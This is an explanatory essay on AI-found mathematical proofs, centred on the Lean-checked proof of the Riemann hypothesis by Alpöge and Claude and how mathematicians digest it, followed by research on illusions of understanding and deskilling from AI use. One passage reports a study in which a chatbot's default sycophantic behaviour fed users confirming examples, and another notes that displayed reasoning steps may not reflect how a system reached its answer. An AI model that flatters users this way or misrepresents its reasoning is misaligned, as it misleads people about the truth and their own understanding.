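According to the newsletter Understanding AI, the sequence began on 20 May, six months to the day before the Riemann announcement, when OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture. Erdős had asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when a given number of points are placed on a flat surface. Four points can form at most five such pairs, by making two equilateral triangles that share a side. He conjectured that the maximum number of pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points.

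In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The European Mathematical Society (2026) called the announcement a milestone but pointed out that the solution closely followed a strategy suggested by Diego Córdoba, Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng. Experts could therefore say where the main idea came from and how the new work related to it, which is a good part of understanding it.

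That became harder in October, when OpenAI released hundreds of manuscripts at once. The Next Web (October 2026) covered the release in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, whereas Understanding AI reported 706 significant results. The two figures probably count different things, since OpenAI wrote more than one manuscript about some results. Withdrawing faulty papers would also lower the number, and OpenAI had warned that the results without a formal proof could contain errors.

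If a specialist needed two months to work through each of 706 results, the whole release would take about 118 years of work.

### What the Riemann hypothesis says

The zeta function starts from the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …, where s is a complex number with real part greater than 1. Mathematicians extend it to every complex number except 1. It is zero at every negative even integer (−2, −4, −6, …) and at infinitely many other points. The Riemann hypothesis is that all these other points have real part 1/2. *The Riemann Hypothesis and Prime Numbers* (2026) mentions a database of more than 103 billion of them, all with real part 1/2.

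The zeros matter because they control how evenly the primes are spread. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and a standard estimate gives about 130 too many. In 1976 Lowell Schoenfeld showed that, if the hypothesis is true, the estimate for primes up to x is off by at most (√x ln x)/(8π) when x is at least 2,657. For a million, that allows an error of about 550.

One of OpenAI's October manuscripts proved a weaker statement, that no zero has a real part greater than 7/8. *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) built on it within the month. In November, *Proof of the Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using ℚ[i]* (2026) gave another argument for a much weaker bound, 599/600. The 7/8 bound already implies this one, so the interest of the November paper must lie in its argument. Mathematicians regularly publish new proofs of known results for this reason.

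### Alpöge's announcement

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a four-page note on his website. He wrote that he believed he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and that the method also covered a generalised version. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes much of the note. Its timeline begins with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October and ends on 16 November.

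Alpöge calls the argument a descendant of Sergei Stepanov's 1969 argument for a simpler problem of the same type. Stepanov counted the solutions of an equation by building a polynomial that is zero many times over at each solution, just as x² is zero twice at 0. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution accounts for 10 of them, there are at most 10 solutions. Finding repeated zeros requires calculus, but a whole number has no variable to differentiate with respect to.

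Divisibility can be used in a similar way. If a positive whole number is divisible by both 2¹⁰ and 3¹⁰, it must be at least 60,466,176, so showing that it is also smaller than that gives a contradiction. According to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, a central idea of the new proof is to construct objects whose high divisibility conflicts with a limit on their size. The proof constructs them using a long chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another. Alpöge says that he found the right setting and that Claude proposed how long the chain should be, which astonished him.

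A reader who has followed this far knows the rough shape of the argument but couldn't reconstruct a page of it, and for parts of the proof Alpöge was not much better off. "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line," he wrote. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports his admission, in a footnote, that he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out. His account of them came from a machine-written summary and, he warned, "might make zero sense". International Business Times UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) names the theory of higher-rank automorphic forms as the area he had mastered least. He expected the Lean code to settle any doubt. So for those parts of his own theorem, Alpöge relied on testimony, though from an exceptionally reliable source.

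The note also said that an English version written by AI ran to more than 250,000 pages. News outlets around the world repeated the figure, and some still do. On 23 November Alpöge explained the figure was a joke. According to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*, he had not expected anyone to take it literally, and he apologised. He also agreed with critics of his code, which he called "full of garbage obviously, but compiles".

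There was some reason to doubt the figure of 250,000. In the same year, the company AxiomMath had its AI agents translate the Stacks Project, an online reference work on algebraic geometry, into Lean. UA.News' *AxiomMath announces verification of the Stacks Project* reports about 7,654 pages of text and 16 million lines of code. At that rate, 17 million lines would correspond to about 8,100 pages. But the rate varies a great deal between projects, and nobody had read the code, so nobody could say that the figure was wrong.

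### What the checkers confirmed

The day after the announcement, the Lean Focused Research Organisation (Lean FRO), a non-profit that develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports the library, issued a joint statement. TASR's *Experti potvrdili dôkaz Riemannovej hypotézy matematika L. Alpögeho*, which follows an Associated Press report, quotes them as fully confident that the proof is correct. They confirmed that the code states the right hypothesis, that it compiles and proves that statement, and that the proof is valid. Dozens of people had built the library on their own computers and obtained the same proof file. The checkers then tested this exported file instead of the original source, so that malicious code in the source could not interfere.

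*Гипотеза Римана* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors. Several independently written checkers accepted the full proof, and two comparison tools confirmed that its five main theorems matched the intended statements. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a log of the checks. A few checks were still running on 22 November, including a second pass by Lean's own kernel.

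The hardest thing to check in such cases is the statement, and here mathematicians had already done that work. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) reported in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* that they had added the theory of the zeta function to Mathlib, along with a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis. The statement is only a few lines long: if zeta is zero at s, and s is neither a negative even integer nor 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. (It has to exclude 1 because Lean gives every function a value everywhere, even where mathematicians leave it undefined.) People wrote this statement more than a year before there was a proof, so Alpöge and Claude could not have changed it to fit theirs.

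*Understanding AI* concludes that the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers had unnoticed bugs. This is nearly right, but the definitions also have to be correct. The checkers' agreement is much better evidence than a referee could give. Alfred Kempe's faulty proof of the four-colour theorem stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the mistake in 1890.

The Clay Mathematics Institute has not accepted the solution yet. Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance among mathematicians.

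### From 17 million lines to six pages

On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, released two shorter versions of the code. Several attempts to explain the proof in ordinary mathematical language followed within another week.

| Date | Version | Length | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 November | Alpöge and Claude, Lean code | about 17 million lines | passed independent checks |
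| 22 November | Michael Rubinstein, written account | 265 pages | incomplete |
| 25 November | Sernau and colleagues, readable Lean code | about 300,000 lines | passed independent checks |
| 25 November | Sernau and colleagues, compact Lean code | about 76,000 lines | passed independent checks |
| by 1 December | rh-lean-roadmap, written account | 1,687 pages | no full human review |
| by 1 December | Bartosz Naskręcki, written account | 1,155 pages | no full human review |
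| 2 December | Olga Holtz, written account | 6 pages | presents the core of the argument |

Mathematicians use the word digestion for this work of simplifying a proof, explaining it and connecting it to what people already know. The compact code is 99.6% shorter than the original, so Alpöge's remark about garbage was fair. But shortening a proof is only part of digesting it. The version meant for reading is four times as long as the compact one because it has to show readers why each step is there, an explanation the kernel doesn't need to check the proof.

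*Hypothèse de Riemann* (2026) reports that Rubinstein, of the University of Waterloo, wrote his account with the help of three AI systems, Claude, Codex and Gemini. He also set out the main argument in 15 steps, which connect the primes with elliptic curves and theta functions. Holtz, a mathematician at Berkeley, drew on Rubinstein's account and Sernau's code for *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*. MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) says that she stripped away the computational detail to show the underlying mechanism.

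The problem of understanding was not solved in twelve days. Six pages can hold the central idea of a proof if they leave the rest to results that experts know, but number theorists need time to find out whether these six pages do that. Still, by early December people had an outline to follow and argue about, and they could look up a doubtful step in code that a machine had already checked. As of 1 December, according to Root.cz, critics had raised some technical points but no serious error.

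Formalisers had usually started with a proof people understood and drawn a blueprint of its statements and how they depend on each other. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes how volunteers with a few free hours at the weekend could each fill in one piece of the blueprint for the prime number theorem. Anthropic also had Claude follow a plan of milestones to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles had proved in the 1990s. For the Riemann hypothesis, people have had to draw the blueprint after the machine finished the proof.

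### Masullo's draft

A second manuscript appeared a few hours after Alpöge's note. Alessandro Maria Masullo had worked for almost twelve years, without AI, on a version of the hypothesis for a larger family of functions. His former supervisor at Stanford, Brian Conrad, had been reading drafts for months, and the two expected to need another year. According to Rzeczpospolita's *Pracował nad dowodem niemal 12 lat i planował jeszcze rok*, Conrad decided that if they stayed silent, people would conclude that human creativity now depends on AI. So Ravi Vakil, president of the American Mathematical Society, posted the 940-page draft on his blog.

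About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of AI models. The draft was also unfinished. On page 522, Masullo had left himself a note to state and prove the main theorems about where the zeros lie.

Alpöge's code proved the theorem before anyone could explain it all. Masullo, by contrast, can explain what he is trying to do and why he expects it to work, but he has not yet proved the theorem. If the gaps in his draft turn out to be fatal, he will still have understood a good deal of mathematics, but not why the Riemann hypothesis is true, because on Hills's account that requires being able to give the right explanation. He would then have been wrong to think he understood it, and formal verification is very good at exposing mistakes of this kind.

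### What a proof is for

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2 June 2026) argues that mathematicians want understanding as well as results. A working group of mathematicians, philosophers and others wrote it, the International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and more than 4,400 people have signed it. The declaration says that proofs give both the highest degree of certainty and an understanding of why their conclusions are true, and it warns that automation could permanently destroy some of the broader understanding of the field. It suggests that mathematical organisations might require human descriptions of the central arguments in results obtained by automated tools.

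If someone had applied that rule strictly in November, Alpöge would have had to withhold his code until he had mastered higher-rank automorphic forms. Instead he released it, and other people produced a shorter version in five days and an outline in less than two weeks. Waiting would have delayed the understanding that the rule is meant to protect. The rule makes more sense as a condition for calling the work finished. The Mathlib Initiative seems to see it this way, since it endorsed the Declaration in September and vouched for the unreadable proof in November. In a joint statement, it and Lean FRO looked forward to mathematicians discussing and explaining the result.

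But the Riemann hypothesis is the easiest case for this approach, because every number theorist wants to know how the proof works. Few of OpenAI's October manuscripts will attract someone like Rubinstein or Holtz. If AI keeps producing theorems at that rate, mathematicians could end up spending most of their time digesting the proofs.

Some mathematicians would say that changes little. Terence Tao, of the University of California, Los Angeles, said in a March interview quoted by Understanding AI that people prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect a proof to require new mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Hector Pasten, a Chilean mathematician, said that a proof that was correct and understood would be "something like a Rosetta Stone", according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*.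 IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家澄清 Claude 证明黎曼猜想争议* reports that Alpöge himself thinks the true proof should be simple, and that many hard steps are a sign that mathematicians haven't yet found the right framework. In his view, the 17 million lines are material for developing better definitions.

Others would say that a checked result is progress even if nobody understands it. Mathematicians have proved many theorems by assuming the Riemann hypothesis or its generalised version, and those that needed only what Alpöge proved are now proved without that assumption. People can use these theorems without understanding his argument.

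They do have to understand his statement. For example, the decimal expansion of 1/7 repeats after six digits (0.142857 142857…), the longest possible repeating block for 7. Emil Artin conjectured that infinitely many primes behave like this, and in 1967 Christopher Hooley proved it on the assumption of a generalised Riemann hypothesis. Artin's conjecture is still unproved, though someone who hears that the generalised hypothesis is now a theorem may think otherwise. Hooley needed the hypothesis for functions attached to certain number fields, and Alpöge's theorem covers only the zeta function and the related functions that Dirichlet introduced. On 29 November AxiomMath announced an extension to some number fields, but it leaves out most of the ones Hooley used. It also assumes three outside theorems as axioms, and somebody still has to check that they match the published versions.

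The proof's value also depends on how much certainty it added, and most number theorists already believed the Riemann hypothesis. They were right to want a proof anyway, because long lists of examples can mislead. The standard estimate for the number of primes up to a given point is too high everywhere anyone has counted, but in 1914 J. E. Littlewood proved that it is sometimes too low. Mathematicians now know that this happens somewhere before 1.4 × 10³¹⁶, far beyond any direct count. Even so, a proof of something nearly everyone believes changes few minds, so more of its value has to come from the explanation. A checked proof with no explanation was therefore worth less for the Riemann hypothesis than it would be for a question whose answer was in doubt.

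### Could AI do the digesting?

The strongest reason not to worry is that AI may also explain the proofs it finds. Claude helped with the shorter code, and AI systems wrote much of the long accounts. Earlier in the year, Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but found something else about the zeta function while trying, and it offered to write up the result as a paper. According to Anthropic, Claude also recommended that a human number theorist check the findings, and Alpöge and his colleague Ralph Furman studied the work to understand it.

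But Lean checks only the code. A written explanation also makes claims about which steps matter and what idea lies behind them, and no proof checker can confirm those. An explanation can link every sentence to a verified theorem and still give the wrong impression of why the result holds. Alpöge warned about this problem with his machine-written summary. An AI's explanation of its own proof needs readers who can find fault with it, just as the explanation of the loose joint did.

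Those who think a checked result is enough and those who expect AI to do the digesting would both leave a great deal to machines, but their predictions differ. If a checked result is enough, number theory should advance about as fast when people and AI systems use the theorem without knowing how the proof works. Counting how many results in the next few years merely cite the theorem and how many adapt its argument would help test this. AxiomMath's extension adapts the argument, and it came nine days after the original, before anyone had finished a full account. If the extension holds up, it suggests that the next step can come before people have digested the last one.

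If AI can digest a proof for people, those who read its explanation should be able to do things that people who know only the theorem can't. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would allow an unusually good test of this. In 1936 Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn described a function that has a symmetry like the zeta function's but also has zeros off the critical line. Any correct proof of the hypothesis must therefore fail at some step when applied to their function. Someone who understands the proof can find that step and say which property of the zeta function the other function lacks. That property probably involves the zeta function's connection with the primes.

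Researchers could give some number theorists an account written by AI and others an account written by people, then take the AI away and ask both groups to find the step. The test would need number theorists who had not seen the answer and accounts that did not give it away. If the two groups did equally well, mathematicians could leave much of the work of digesting proofs to AI and still understand them. If the readers of the AI's account could only repeat it, while new theorems kept arriving just as fast, mathematics would be advancing without mathematicians understanding it, and they would have to decide whether they wanted that.

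## Testing whether someone understands, and why people misjudge it

It would be much easier to ask the two groups of number theorists how well they understood the proof, but people often misjudge their own understanding.

### Zips and can openers

In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named one form of this mistake the illusion of explanatory depth. It is the belief that one could explain how something works in more detail than one really can. Gaviria and Corredor (2024), in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, describe the procedure:

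1. Participants learned to rate understanding on a seven-point scale, using examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zips and can openers.
3. They wrote a step-by-step explanation of how four of them worked.
4. They answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again.

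The second ratings were lower. Later researchers used data from two of the original studies to estimate the drop at a moderate half a standard deviation or so (d = 0.49). People overestimated themselves less on facts, film plots and procedures such as cooking pasta. One likely reason is that people who try to recall the capital of Mongolia find out immediately whether they can, while people who can picture and use a zip may not notice that they can't explain how it works until they try.

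Other studies have found the illusion again. Körner, Schütz and Petersen found it for devices in three preregistered studies with 607 people in total (*It doesn’t matter if you are in charge of the trees*, 2024). Mills and Keil found it in children of about seven and nine (*Knowing the limits of one’s understanding*, 2004). Its causes are less certain. Gaviria and Corredor had earlier found that people overestimate themselves more on subjects they feel they ought to know about, but they did not find this effect again when they tested 255 students on their country's history.

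Expertise doesn't reliably keep people from overestimating their understanding. Gaviria and Corredor report that Matthew Fisher and Keil found that graduates overestimated how well they could explain topics from their field of study, but not everyday topics. People often check an AI's work in the field they trained in, so they should be most careful there about trusting their sense of understanding.

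Ratings may drop partly because people come to interpret the question differently. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to know how to connect it. A participant might first rate how well they can use a zip and later how well they can explain one. Comparing people's ratings with what they can do avoids this problem. In *Explaining public understanding of the concepts of climate change, nutrition, poverty*, over 70% of people said they could explain climate change, but only about 41% could pick out the correct definition and explanation from three options for each, which is easier than giving an explanation themselves.

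### Searching the internet

*Searching for Explanations* (Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Keil, 2015) reports nine experiments on whether the internet makes this worse. Some participants looked up explanations online, then rated how well they could explain things they had not looked up. They rated themselves higher than people who had not searched did. The researchers assigned people to the groups at random, so the groups should have known about the same amount. According to Fisher, people were counting information on the internet as their own knowledge, even when the search engine gave them no useful answers.

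*Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability* (Eliseev and Marsh, 2023) replicated the effect in four experiments. People who searched for explanations rated their ability to explain higher than people who read the same explanations without searching. A conference poster, *Online Search Begets Online Search, but Not Always Inflated Metacognitive Judgments* (Bittner and Storm, 2021), found no conclusive evidence that searching changes how people judge their own knowledge. This doesn't show that searching has no effect, and the replications make an effect more likely, though it may depend on how researchers set up the experiment.

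### What chatbots add

Unlike a search engine, a chatbot gives people a finished explanation instead of pages to read. *Overconfidence without Understanding*, a preprint, reports an experiment in which 102 university students predicted how well they could explain the answers to four questions. One group first asked a custom version of ChatGPT, whose answers the researchers had controlled in advance. The illusion of explanatory depth was larger in this group. Controlling the answers was sensible, since some students might otherwise have got better explanations than others. To test whether the chatbot itself made the difference, researchers would also need a group that read the same answers on a printed page, much as Eliseev and Marsh separated searching from reading.

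In *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026) measured both learning and confidence. They interviewed 16 students and used the findings to build Deep3, a system that could work with people through guided hints, contrasts, or what they call future-self explanations. They compared these methods with an ordinary chatbot. The chatbot's users felt they understood a lot but learned the least, while people who used guided hints learned the most. Future-self explanations took more mental effort, but their users judged their own understanding most accurately.

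So the method that taught people the most was not the one that best showed them how much they had learned. A student may need one kind of help to learn and another to find out whether they have. (Studies disagree about how much chatbots reduce learning. PsyPost's *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search* reports that they do, while *Learning and engaging with AI* (2026) found similar memory performance with different tools.)

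Daniela Fernandes, Robin Welsch and colleagues asked whether people who use AI can tell how well they have done. In their first study, 246 people used AI to answer 20 logic questions from the US law school admission test. They scored about three points higher than an earlier sample of people without AI, but overestimated their scores by about four points. PsyPost's *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* describes the second study, in which 452 people worked with or without AI and could earn a bonus for estimating their score correctly. The AI group again did better, and people still overestimated their scores despite the bonus.

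These studies show that people had trouble judging how good their AI-assisted answers were, which anyone who delegates work needs to be able to do. They don't directly show how people judge their own understanding, because the scores partly measure the AI's ability. According to HIIT's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, most users asked the AI once and accepted the result. Welsch suggests that more exchanges might help people judge themselves better.

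That probably depends on what the AI does in those exchanges. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which people had to discover a hidden rule while talking to a chatbot. In the classic version, you see the numbers 2, 4, 6 and try to work out the rule behind them. Suppose you guess "three consecutive even numbers", but the rule is "any three numbers in increasing order". You ask for another example and get 8, 10, 12.

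If the numbers go up to 20, 8 sets of three fit your guess (consecutive even numbers) and 1,140 fit the real rule (increasing numbers). If the example were picked at random from all those that fit the rule, you would be about 140 times as likely to get 8, 10, 12 if your guess were right as if the real rule were. But if the chatbot chose 8, 10, 12 because you had told it your guess, the example is no evidence that you are right. In the experiment, a popular chatbot's default behaviour had much the same effect as giving people confirming evidence. They became more confident without getting closer to the truth. Further questions help only if some of them could show that you are wrong, such as whether 1, 2, 10 fits the rule.

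Many chatbots also show steps of "reasoning" before an answer. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that these steps make a system look like a person thinking, which makes people more likely to defer to it. They point out that the steps don't always reflect how the system reached its answer, and they want to discourage people from asking for reasons at all. This is reasonable advice for a doctor tempted to trust a diagnosis because of the reasons shown with it, but it goes too far for a student who asks why summers are warm. She wants an explanation of the seasons, which can be correct even if it misdescribes how the system produced its answer.

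### Oracles, Surrogates, Quants and Arbiters

Scientists are used to finding out that they were wrong, so one might expect them to be more careful. The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett doubt it. Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, reviewed papers about how AI could improve research and found four roles that scientists imagine for it:

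- An Oracle reads and summarises more papers than anyone could, and suggests hypotheses.
- A Surrogate produces data that would be hard or expensive to collect, for example by simulating people who answer a survey.
- A Quant analyses data too large or complicated for people to handle.
- An Arbiter reviews papers and predicts which findings other laboratories could replicate.

Each role is meant to save time or remove human bias. Each also makes the others more useful, since Surrogates produce data for Quants to analyse, and the extra papers need Arbiters to review them and Oracles to summarise them. Messeri and Crockett worry that scientists will start to treat these systems as trusted colleagues and mistake the systems' apparent understanding for their own. People already do something similar with human experts. In one experiment they cite, people who learned that scientists understood a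 phenomenon said they understood it better themselves, though they had learned nothing about how it worked.

They describe three illusions that could follow. The first is the illusion of explanatory depth. A scientist whose Quant predicts something with 97% accuracy may think they understand it, although the orbit network predicted planets' orbits far more accurately without revealing the law of gravity.

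The second is an illusion of exploratory breadth, in which scientists believe they are exploring every hypothesis they could test, but are exploring only those they can test with AI. A psychologist could use AI to put ten thousand survey questions to simulated people in an afternoon, but not to observe how real people behave when a stranger drops their shopping. Similarly, when online studies became popular in social science, researchers relied more on what people reported about themselves and less on observing their behaviour.

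The third is an illusion of objectivity, in which scientists believe that an AI has no point of view or can represent everyone's, when it actually reflects its developers' choices and its training data. Messeri and Crockett compare this with the time when scientists came from similar backgrounds and mistook what they had in common for neutrality. Scientists could see this mistake only after people from different backgrounds had joined them.

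The second and third illusions could hide a narrowing of science from the people doing it. If psychologists stop running experiments that simulated people can't take part in, no failed result will tell them what they are missing. They will publish more papers than before, which will look like progress. Messeri and Crockett compare such a field to a farm that grows a single crop, which is efficient until a disease arrives. They think AI carries little risk when scientists use it for routine tasks or for work they could do themselves, but that even competent users can contribute to the narrowing. (Whether research topics have in fact become narrower is something researchers can measure.)

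The article is a warning based on proposals for AI and on older psychology experiments, many of them with members of the public, so it can't show how often scientists fall for these illusions. Heck (2026), writing about science in general in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, raises a question that also applies to the article. Every scientific explanation is incomplete, so does every scientist have an illusion of understanding? Heck thinks scientists can avoid this by treating explanations as provisional and trying to disprove them, for instance by writing down their predictions and methods before collecting data. Dora has no illusion if she uses AlphaFold2 while admitting that she doesn't know how her enzyme folds. Messeri and Crockett could agree, since their definition of an illusion requires a false belief about how much one understands.

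AI also doesn't always narrow what scientists consider. For example, no person had thought of the gravitational-wave detector designs that Krenn's group could not explain. But this example doesn't refute Messeri and Crockett either, because a laboratory can look at more designs while its field as a whole asks fewer kinds of question.

### Fiona and the seasons

Anyone who wants to know whether they understand something needs to try a task they could fail. Suppose Fiona, a student in London, asks a chatbot why summers are warm. Someone could test her in five ways.

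They could start by asking her to close her laptop and explain. She says that the Earth's axis is tilted about 23 degrees, so in June the northern half leans towards the sun and gets steeper sunlight for more hours a day. Many teachers would give this correct answer full marks. If she had had nothing to say, she would have discovered a gap that a self-rating could have hidden. But some people know more than they can put into words, and someone who had only memorised the chatbot's answer would also pass.

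The next question is what would change if the tilt were only 10 degrees. Fiona says London would be colder all year because it would lean less towards the sun. She can recite the sentence she learned about June, but she hasn't seen what it implies about December, when London would lean less away from the sun. Summers would be cooler, but winters would be milder. London's noon sun is now about 62 degrees above the horizon at midsummer and 15 degrees at midwinter. With a 10-degree tilt, those figures would be about 48 and 28. The sunlight reaching a square metre of flat ground is proportional to the sine of that angle, so, ignoring the atmosphere, midsummer noon now brings about 3.4 times as much as midwinter noon. With the smaller tilt, it would bring only about 1.6 times as much.

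This test catches mistakes that people's own ratings miss. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes a study by Michael Chromik and colleagues in which people felt they understood an AI system after reading explanations of its behaviour, but were poor at predicting its decisions in new cases. An experiment or a simulation can also sometimes show which prediction was right even when no expert knows the explanation. But Ben could pass with a formula or a lucky guess. Asking several questions makes lucky guesses less of a problem. If each question has three possible answers (warmer, colder or the same), someone who guesses will get one question right a third of the time, but all five out of five only about once in 243 attempts.

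A third way is to give her an unfamiliar case. Would a planet with no tilt have seasons if its orbit took it much closer to its star at one end than at the other? It would, because the whole planet would warm and cool together as its distance from the star changed. Someone relying on Fiona's sentence will probably say no, because there is no tilt. To work this out, a person has to know why tilt matters on Earth and what else could cause seasons. It is hard to find a case that is unfamiliar to the student. One who has read about such a planet may just be remembering it, and one who fails may understand the Earth's seasons but know too little about orbits.

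The tester could also plant an error. Suppose they give Fiona a good explanation of the seasons with one sentence added, saying that the Earth is also closer to the sun in June. She could catch it by noticing that June would then tend to be warmer in Australia too, where it is winter. Of the five tests, this is the most like checking an AI's work. But she could easily pass without understanding, by remembering that the Earth is closest to the sun in January or by looking it up, as opposing counsel did with Sullivan & Cromwell's citations. A student who objects to everything will catch every error, so the tester should mix in some pages without errors and count how often she objects to those. Even a student who does well may miss a different kind of mistake, such as an omission.

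Finally, someone can ask Fiona a hostile question: if the Earth is closest to the sun in January, when London is cold, isn't her explanation backwards? A good answer accepts the fact and explains why it matters little. The distance varies by only about 3%, which changes the strength of sunlight by about 7% for the whole planet, while the tilt more than triples London's noon sunlight between midwinter and midsummer. If Fiona can say this, she can defend her explanation against hostile criticism, which is part of what Heidari and Mohseni ask of a scientific community. But a shy student may do badly despite understanding the seasons, and a confident one may hide her confusion, so the questioner has to know the subject well enough to judge the answers. A chatbot can ask hostile questions too, though one that tends to agree with people may accept a bad answer.

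In all five tests Fiona can keep her calculator but not the chatbot, which could answer every question for her.

### One benchmark for people and machines

Kristian Gonzalez Barman, Sascha Caron, Henk de Regt and colleagues proposed a more formal version of such tests in *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines* (2024). Like Hills, they treat understanding as a set of abilities, so the same questions can test a person or an AI. The easiest of their three levels of questions asks for information, such as the size of the Earth's tilt. The second asks for an explanation, and the hardest asks what would happen if things were different. Fiona would do well on the first two levels and badly on the third.

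This is a good way to compare people and machines, but the same score can mean different things. An AI may have read thousands of explanations of the seasons, and the benchmark's questions too if they were published, so it may only need to remember an answer that Fiona has to work out. Testers would need to keep writing new questions.

They would also have to test people without access to AI, since Anna could get an excellent score by copying from hers. Even if a laboratory relied on an AI that got every question right, it would still have to test its staff to find out whether any of them understood the answers.

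## What delegation does to a person's skill: the experiments

The laboratory's staff could fail such a test for different reasons. A young researcher who had always used the AI might never have learned the work, while an older one might have learned it and then lost the skill through lack of practice. People call both deskilling, but detecting them takes different studies. For the first, researchers have to compare beginners who learn with and without AI. For the second, they have to retest experts after a period of using it. Someone who can do the work well alone may also accept a wrong answer from an AI, and a test without AI would miss this.

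To find out what people have learned, researchers have to test them without the AI, but they often don't. *AI-Augmented Inquiry and Regulation in Hybrid Systems* (Kuhn, Gerjets and colleagues, 2026) repeats the criticism that much of the research reporting benefits for learning measured how well people did while they could still use the AI.

### Programmers learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, did take the AI away before testing people. They recruited 52 programmers, more than half with at least seven years' experience. None had used Trio, a library (a collection of ready-made code) for programs that do several things at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with it. A random half could use an assistant built on GPT-4o, which could write both programs in full. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on Trio's main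 ideas, what pieces of code do and finding errors.

The AI group scored 50% on average and the others scored 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The gap was 0.74 standard deviations (p = 0.010). If scores follow a bell curve, about 77% of the people who worked without AI would score above the AI group's average. But with only 26 people in each group, the true gap could plausibly be from about 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

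The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors, compared with one for the typical AI user. Some of these errors came from misunderstanding Trio, so fixing them meant learning how it works. The gap in scores between the two groups was largest on questions about finding errors. This suggests that people learned from their mistakes, although the experiment did not test that directly.

Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings and sorted most of the AI users by what they asked for:

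| What they asked the AI to do | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Answer a question or two, then write all the code | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Fix or check the code again and again | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
| Write the code, then answer questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Write code and explain it | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
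| Answer questions about ideas only | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |

The people who asked only about ideas did about as well as those without AI. The two who scored 86% began much like the people who handed over everything, but then asked about the code the AI gave them. These groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the AI. Those who asked follow-up questions may have been keener to learn, so we can't tell from the table whether asking them would have raised anyone else's score.

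In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke objects to the result on speed. He points out that half the AI users retyped some or all of the AI's code by hand instead of pasting it, and that without them the AI group was 25% faster. He also argues that people who learn less from each task may still learn more overall if they do more tasks. Someone who learns three-quarters as much per task would need to do a third more tasks to learn the same amount. This could happen, but only if they keep learning something new from the later tasks, and programmers who just paste the code may not.

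Goedecke accepts the main finding, that people who hand over the whole problem learn much less. But the study covers about an hour, and the programmers had little reason to learn Trio. Shen and Tamkin had told them to finish as fast as they could.

### School mathematics with two chatbots

School pupils are supposed to be learning, so an experiment in their own classrooms avoids part of this problem. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025) is the best known. It involved nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classes at a large Turkish high school, with four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023 (PsyPost, *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*). Some classes practised with an ordinary chatbot running GPT-4, some with a version that gave hints and held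 back the answer, and some with only their books and notes. All then took a test without help.

KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that pupils with the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than those without AI, but scored 17% worse on the test. Pupils with the hint-giving version solved 127% more and did no better or worse on the test. According to Knowledge at Wharton, pupils who used AI overestimated how much they had learned.

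The two chatbots differed in accuracy as well as in whether they gave hints or answers, so the trial can't separate the effects of the two. The researchers had given the chatbot that gave hints the correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes, whereas the ordinary one got only about half of the problems right. Pupils who used the ordinary one may have done worse partly because they copied bad explanations, and a newer model would make fewer such mistakes. The pupils also took each test soon after practising, so the trial can't show whether the gap lasted.

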